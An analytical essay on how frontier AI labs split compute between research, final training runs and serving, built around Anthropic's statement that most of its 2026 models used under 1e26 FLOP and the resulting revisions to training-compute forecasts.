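Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute budget in 2024, starting from reports of its total compute expenses. OpenAI rented nearly all its chips, so its cloud bills covered practically all of its computing. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or published from April 2024 to March 2025. The final run produces the released model and doesn't include the "derisking" runs that developers do beforehand to prepare for it.

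According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. About $500 million of this went to final training runs, including the one for GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training data generated by models).

OpenAI also used compute to serve its models to users. Epoch AI estimates that this took roughly half of the company's compute in 2025 and a smaller share in 2024. The final training runs of 2024 therefore took between 5% and 10% of all the compute OpenAI paid for. Those runs covered several models, so the largest run took a smaller share.

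These are shares of spending. Final runs' share of operations could be higher, because their chips stay busy, while chips used for experiments are often idle between jobs or while engineers fix a failed one. If utilization was 40% for final runs and 20% for other R&D work, final runs would have done about 18% of the R&D operations for 10% of the money.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can copy what already works, so final runs would take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, because about 40% of its training total comes from a rough estimate for one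 video model.

Dean gave the largest run a bigger share. The 2024 pretraining run he described used 40% of OpenAI's fleet for four months, or 13% of the year's chip time. He also gave Agent-1's run 40% of the fleet, but for eight months, which doubled the share of a year's chip time.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's largest run of that period, at about 3e26 FLOP of pretraining by Nesov's estimate. According to Lockwood's notes on *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company had to train it across several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute. Dean had thought the links between OpenAI's data centers were probably too weak for a run larger than its biggest cluster. The clusters may have been close together, but the size of one cluster evidently didn't strictly limit the size of a run.

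OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning, which at the time gave better returns than more pretraining. OpenAI could apply reinforcement learning to a smaller model and release the result quickly. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to wait because of competition.

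Figures published since then support this explanation. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. On OpenAI's measure, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, while o3, an earlier reasoning model, had 0.902. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 机器之心. Reinforcement learning presumably made o3 more capable despite its weaker base model.

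OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its R&D compute spending grew. Epoch AI puts that spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's final run cost at most $500 million. If compute prices didn't rise, GPT-5's final run cost less than that, which is under 6% of projected R&D compute spending for 2025.

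Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss of 0.761 is far below GPT-4.5's. But better algorithms and data also lower the loss, so we can't tell from the lower loss whether the forecast was right.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its models, a split of about 60 to 40, according to Epoch AI. The press reported the R&D figure as the cost of training. Epoch AI derived the serving figure from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%.

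In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that the public should be able to track how AI labs allocate their compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation, and also measures how much AI research AI itself does and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic said it would expect the numbers to change if labs coordinated to slow development, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

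Knowing exactly how a lab splits its compute between research and serving doesn't give the size of a single run. On December 4, 2026, two Anthropic co-founders gave an upper limit for most of the company's recent runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 1e26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same points on X. Many of the models had used considerably less than 1e26 FLOP.

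"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which could include Anthropic's largest models, and neither Kaplan nor McCandlish gave a figure for any particular model. The total seems to include reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining, based on a clarification from McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

It presumably leaves out experiments, and perhaps some of the work on related models. Developers can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and may not count the larger model's compute toward the smaller one. Nesov suspects that Anthropic improved Opus 4.8 this way. If so, producing Opus 4.8 took more compute than its own training used.

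### A run of 1e26 FLOP beside the fleet

A million H100-equivalents working for 90 days at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision would perform:

1 million × 9.89e14 FLOP/s × 7.78 million seconds × 40% = 3.1e27 FLOP

A run of 1e26 FLOP is about 3% of that. The table repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's fleet:

| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Capacity in 90 days | Share used by a 1e26 run |
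|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024, median | 209,000 | 6.4e26 FLOP | 16% |
| End of 2025, low | 842,000 | 2.6e27 FLOP | 3.9% |
| End of 2025, median | 1.19 million | 3.7e27 FLOP | 2.7% |
| End of 2025, high | 1.72 million | 5.3e27 FLOP | 1.9% |

The date of the run affects its share of compute more than the uncertainty about the fleet's size does. Anthropic's fleet grew almost sixfold in 2025, and the models it released in early 2026 must have done much of their training before the end of that year. If the fleet had 500,000 H100-equivalents, a plausible number for mid-2025, a 1e26 FLOP run would have taken 6.5% of it for 90 days. The same run would take a smaller share later. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You traces the company's compute and infrastructure spending from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of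 2026. If the fleet tripled after the end of 2025, the run would take less than 1% of it over the same number of days.

Estimating the share from Anthropic's budget gives a similar result. At 40% utilization, 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, in the middle of Denain and Wu's assumed range, this would cost $140 million, or 3.4% of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025. Anthropic trained several models, so its final runs together may have used a share closer to OpenAI's 10%.

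Reinforcement learning tends to run at lower utilization than pretraining, so it makes a run's share of chip time larger than its share of operations. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. If half of the 1e26 FLOP was pretraining at 40% utilization and half was reinforcement learning at 10%, the run would occupy about 7% of the median 2025 fleet for 90 days, instead of 2.7%.

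Even so, most of the 2026 models used far less of Anthropic's fleet than chip-supply forecasters had assumed a lab's largest run would. Epoch AI's 2024 study allowed that run 80% of a lab's compute, and Dean assumed 40%. But the statement isn't enough to test those percentages for Anthropic's largest run, because a model that used 1e27 FLOP, or 27% of the median 2025 fleet for 90 days, could easily be among the exceptions.

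### Nesov's correction

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained Opus 4.x, its series of large models from 2025 and early 2026, with 3e26 FLOP. He revised this on December 5 in a reply to backslashN, reading McCandlish's statement as implying that some Opus models used less than 1e26 FLOP, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

His original guess relied partly on the price of using the model. Subtracting an assumed profit margin from the price gives the cost of processing a token, and so the chip time it takes. Chip time and an assumed utilization give the operations per token, which depend mainly on the number of active parameters and so can be used to estimate it. Given that estimate and an assumed number of training tokens per parameter, the formula used for Llama 3 gives the training compute.

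| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilization when serving | 60% to 70% | about 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Pretraining compute | 3e26 FLOP | about 7e25 FLOP |

Nesov did not state the revised total, but it follows from the other numbers:

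6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) = 7.3e25 FLOP

Calculating from the chips gives about the same result. Half as many chips, each running at half the speed because of the 16-bit format, would perform a quarter of the operations in the same time. The run lasts about 87 days at 40% utilization in both versions.

A forecaster who starts from chip supply needs only the first two rows to estimate a training run's compute. Serving utilization and tokens per parameter matter when an outsider works backward from prices instead. The price method is very sensitive to errors in model size. If tokens rise in proportion to parameters, training compute rises with the square of the model's size. Cutting the model by 31%, as Nesov did, therefore roughly halves the estimate even if tokens per parameter stay the same.

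The fourfold error combines a twofold overestimate of the run's share of the lab's chip time with a twofold overestimate of operations from assuming 8-bit training. This split is a guess, because Nesov chose the new values to fit Anthropic's upper limit and other combinations would fit it too. For instance, Anthropic could have trained in 8-bit formats on even fewer chips.

Nesov doesn't think the limit applies to Anthropic's largest models. He considers the statement consistent with higher totals for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. In one example, he supposes that Fable 5.0 used 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, which would be 8% of the compute from Anthropic's median 2025 fleet over 90 days.

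### Duration, utilization and precision on newer chips

These calculations assume 90 days because Anthropic's statement gives only a total. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020, faster than the 20% a year in its 2024 study. Longer training accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

This can't continue for long, because a lab that starts a run early has to use older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic progress makes training three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together, a year's delay makes each dollar of training 4.05 times as effective. A lab with a fixed release date has to trade this gain against lost training time, and the best length comes out at:

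1 / ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI expected runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the optimal run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms improved sixfold a year, and at that rate the same formula would give 5.7 months. A forecast that assumed eight-month runs for 2026, as Dean's did for Agent-1, might therefore be too high on this step as well.

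Labs can also resume pretraining a model they have already released. Nesov infers from the loss curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this. Such a model's training duration could mean the length of the latest stage or of all the stages together, and the two might differ by many months.

Utilization has been a smaller source of error. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, measured how fast H100s trained a model the size of GPT-3 with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Utilization in 16-bit arithmetic on the same 128 chips rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December. A forecaster who assumed constant utilization over that year could have underestimated it by a factor of 1.6.

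Later tests on Llama 3 405B reached about 54% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic and 43% in FP8, on clusters of up to 2,304 H100s. Meta had reached 41% in 16-bit on 16,384 H100s. FP8 doubles the chip's peak speed, but because utilization was lower, switching to it made training only about 1.6 times as fast. A forecaster who doubles the chip's speed for FP8 but keeps the 16-bit utilization would overestimate training speed by about 25%.

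Newer chips took a while to become useful for large runs. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that no one had completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that joins 72 GPUs in one rack. Its software was immature and the connections inside the rack kept failing. Patel and Nishball expected considerable improvement by the end of the year. Estimates of a lab's fleet in mid-2025 could therefore include GB200s that weren't ready for a large run.

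The number format will matter more with the next generation of chips. Nesov estimates that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, compared with 2 times for H100s. For a run on Rubin chips, assuming the wrong format could make a prediction too high or too low by a factor of more than four, even if the number of chips is right.

### Why the runs used so little of the fleet

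Serving demand explains little of the gap. Anthropic spent about 40% of its 2025 compute budget on serving. Excluding that share from the median 2025 capacity raises the portion used by a 1e26 run only from 2.7% to 4.6%. Demand may still have kept runs small indirectly if labs shortened training to release products sooner, as Epoch AI suggests OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, which used only a tenth of the R&D budget. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that models practice on.

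Anthropic's total of 1e26 operations reportedly includes the reinforcement learning that went into the released model. That reinforcement learning can take up a larger share of the chip time than of the operations, but reinforcement learning can't explain how the rest of the fleet was used unless labs also do a great deal of it in experiments or on models they don't release.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives one reason why a lab preferred experiments to a larger final run, which is that reasoning training offered comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, thought this would be temporary. He thought reasoning still had easy gains left, and that labs would return to scaling pretraining once those gains became harder to get.

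A lab can improve its models without better pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Kaplan puts most weight on algorithms, which he thinks have dominated recent growth in capabilities. He wrote that a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 1e26 FLOP. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, 1e26 FLOP in late 2026 would achieve as much as 6e26 FLOP a year earlier or 3.6e27 two years earlier. At Epoch AI's threefold rate, the figures are 3e26 and 9e26.

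The loss figures support part of this. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 in June 2026, and Opus 5.5 reached 0.243 in September, though Opus is the smaller model line. Nesov infers from this that Anthropic had found new methods, equivalent to about three times as much compute. But Anthropic didn't say how much compute either model used, and Opus 5.5 may have trained on more data than Fable 5.

Better algorithms don't fully explain small runs, though. They make each operation more valuable, so a lab could still use an equally large run to train a much better model. They explain why Anthropic could reach the frontier with less than 1e26 FLOP, but the choice to stop there depends on what else it could do with the chips.

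Experiments and algorithms may be a single explanation, because labs find better algorithms by running experiments. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

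Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that less than half of the acceleration comes from AI itself, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. He argues that if AI produces more research ideas, a lab has a reason to buy more compute to test them, so part of the acceleration should be attributed to that compute. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes AI. Quadrupling the compute alone would then make progress 4^0.45, or almost 1.9, times as fast.

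If he is right, a lab might reasonably keep its final runs small while its fleet grows, as long as more experiments improve its models faster than longer training would. The formula is a simple model and its exponents are uncertain, but this explanation fits both OpenAI's budget and Kaplan's account, and it seems better than one based on serving demand.

Anthropic may have made much larger runs without disclosing their size. It trained three strong models, one each in August, September and November 2026, that it hadn't released by December, so the statement about released models doesn't cover them. Nesov thinks even the strongest of the three may be a new Fable-sized model that benefits from better methods, and he expects the next larger model to start pretraining in January 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay its next frontier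 pretraining run by at least six weeks.

Nesov now guesses that this run will use 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, instead of the 6e27 in 8-bit he had expected. If Anthropic's fleet has tripled since the end of 2025, 1.5e27 FLOP would be about 14% of the fleet's capacity over 90 days. The largest run could therefore use several times as large a share of the fleet as an ordinary release does.

### The 4e27 and model-count forecasts

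Dean's 4e27 FLOP for Agent-1 was a forecast for the leading lab, which Anthropic was not at the end of 2025, at least by number of chips. Applying his assumptions to Anthropic's median fleet gives a fairer comparison:

1.19 million × 1e15 FLOP/s × 40% × 243 days × 30% = 3e27 FLOP

This is more than 30 times the compute of most Claude models released in 2026. If Fable 5.0 used 3e26 FLOP, its overshoot factor would be 10, close to the 8 to 13 that GPT-4.5 implied for OpenAI. The calculation starts from Anthropic's estimated fleet, so it excludes any error in estimating the world's chip supply or the lab's share of it, and the whole factor comes from later steps. Anthropic hasn't published the run's share of its compute or the run's duration, so how much each contributed to the factor is unknown.

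The 4e27 FLOP run that Nesov forecast for Abilene couldn't have finished before 2027, so the Claude figures aren't a direct test of it, but they weaken his assumption that OpenAI would use the whole site for one model.

The model-count forecasts didn't require such large runs. Kumar and Manning expected 24 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI expected about 30. Anthropic is one of the few companies with enough chips to train many models of that size, but most of its 2026 releases don't count toward the total, so other developers would have to make up the difference to reach the median. GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 are all above the threshold by outside estimates, but three models only reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. Labs disclose so little that there may be others, so the forecasts look somewhat high but not clearly wrong.

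For laws with a fixed threshold, the exact count matters less than which models fall below it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 1e26 FLOP in defining the models they cover, according to 机器之心, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 1e25. Kumar and Manning also forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 1e25 by the end of 2028. Anthropic's disclosure does little to change this forecast, because a model well below 1e26 can still be above 1e25.
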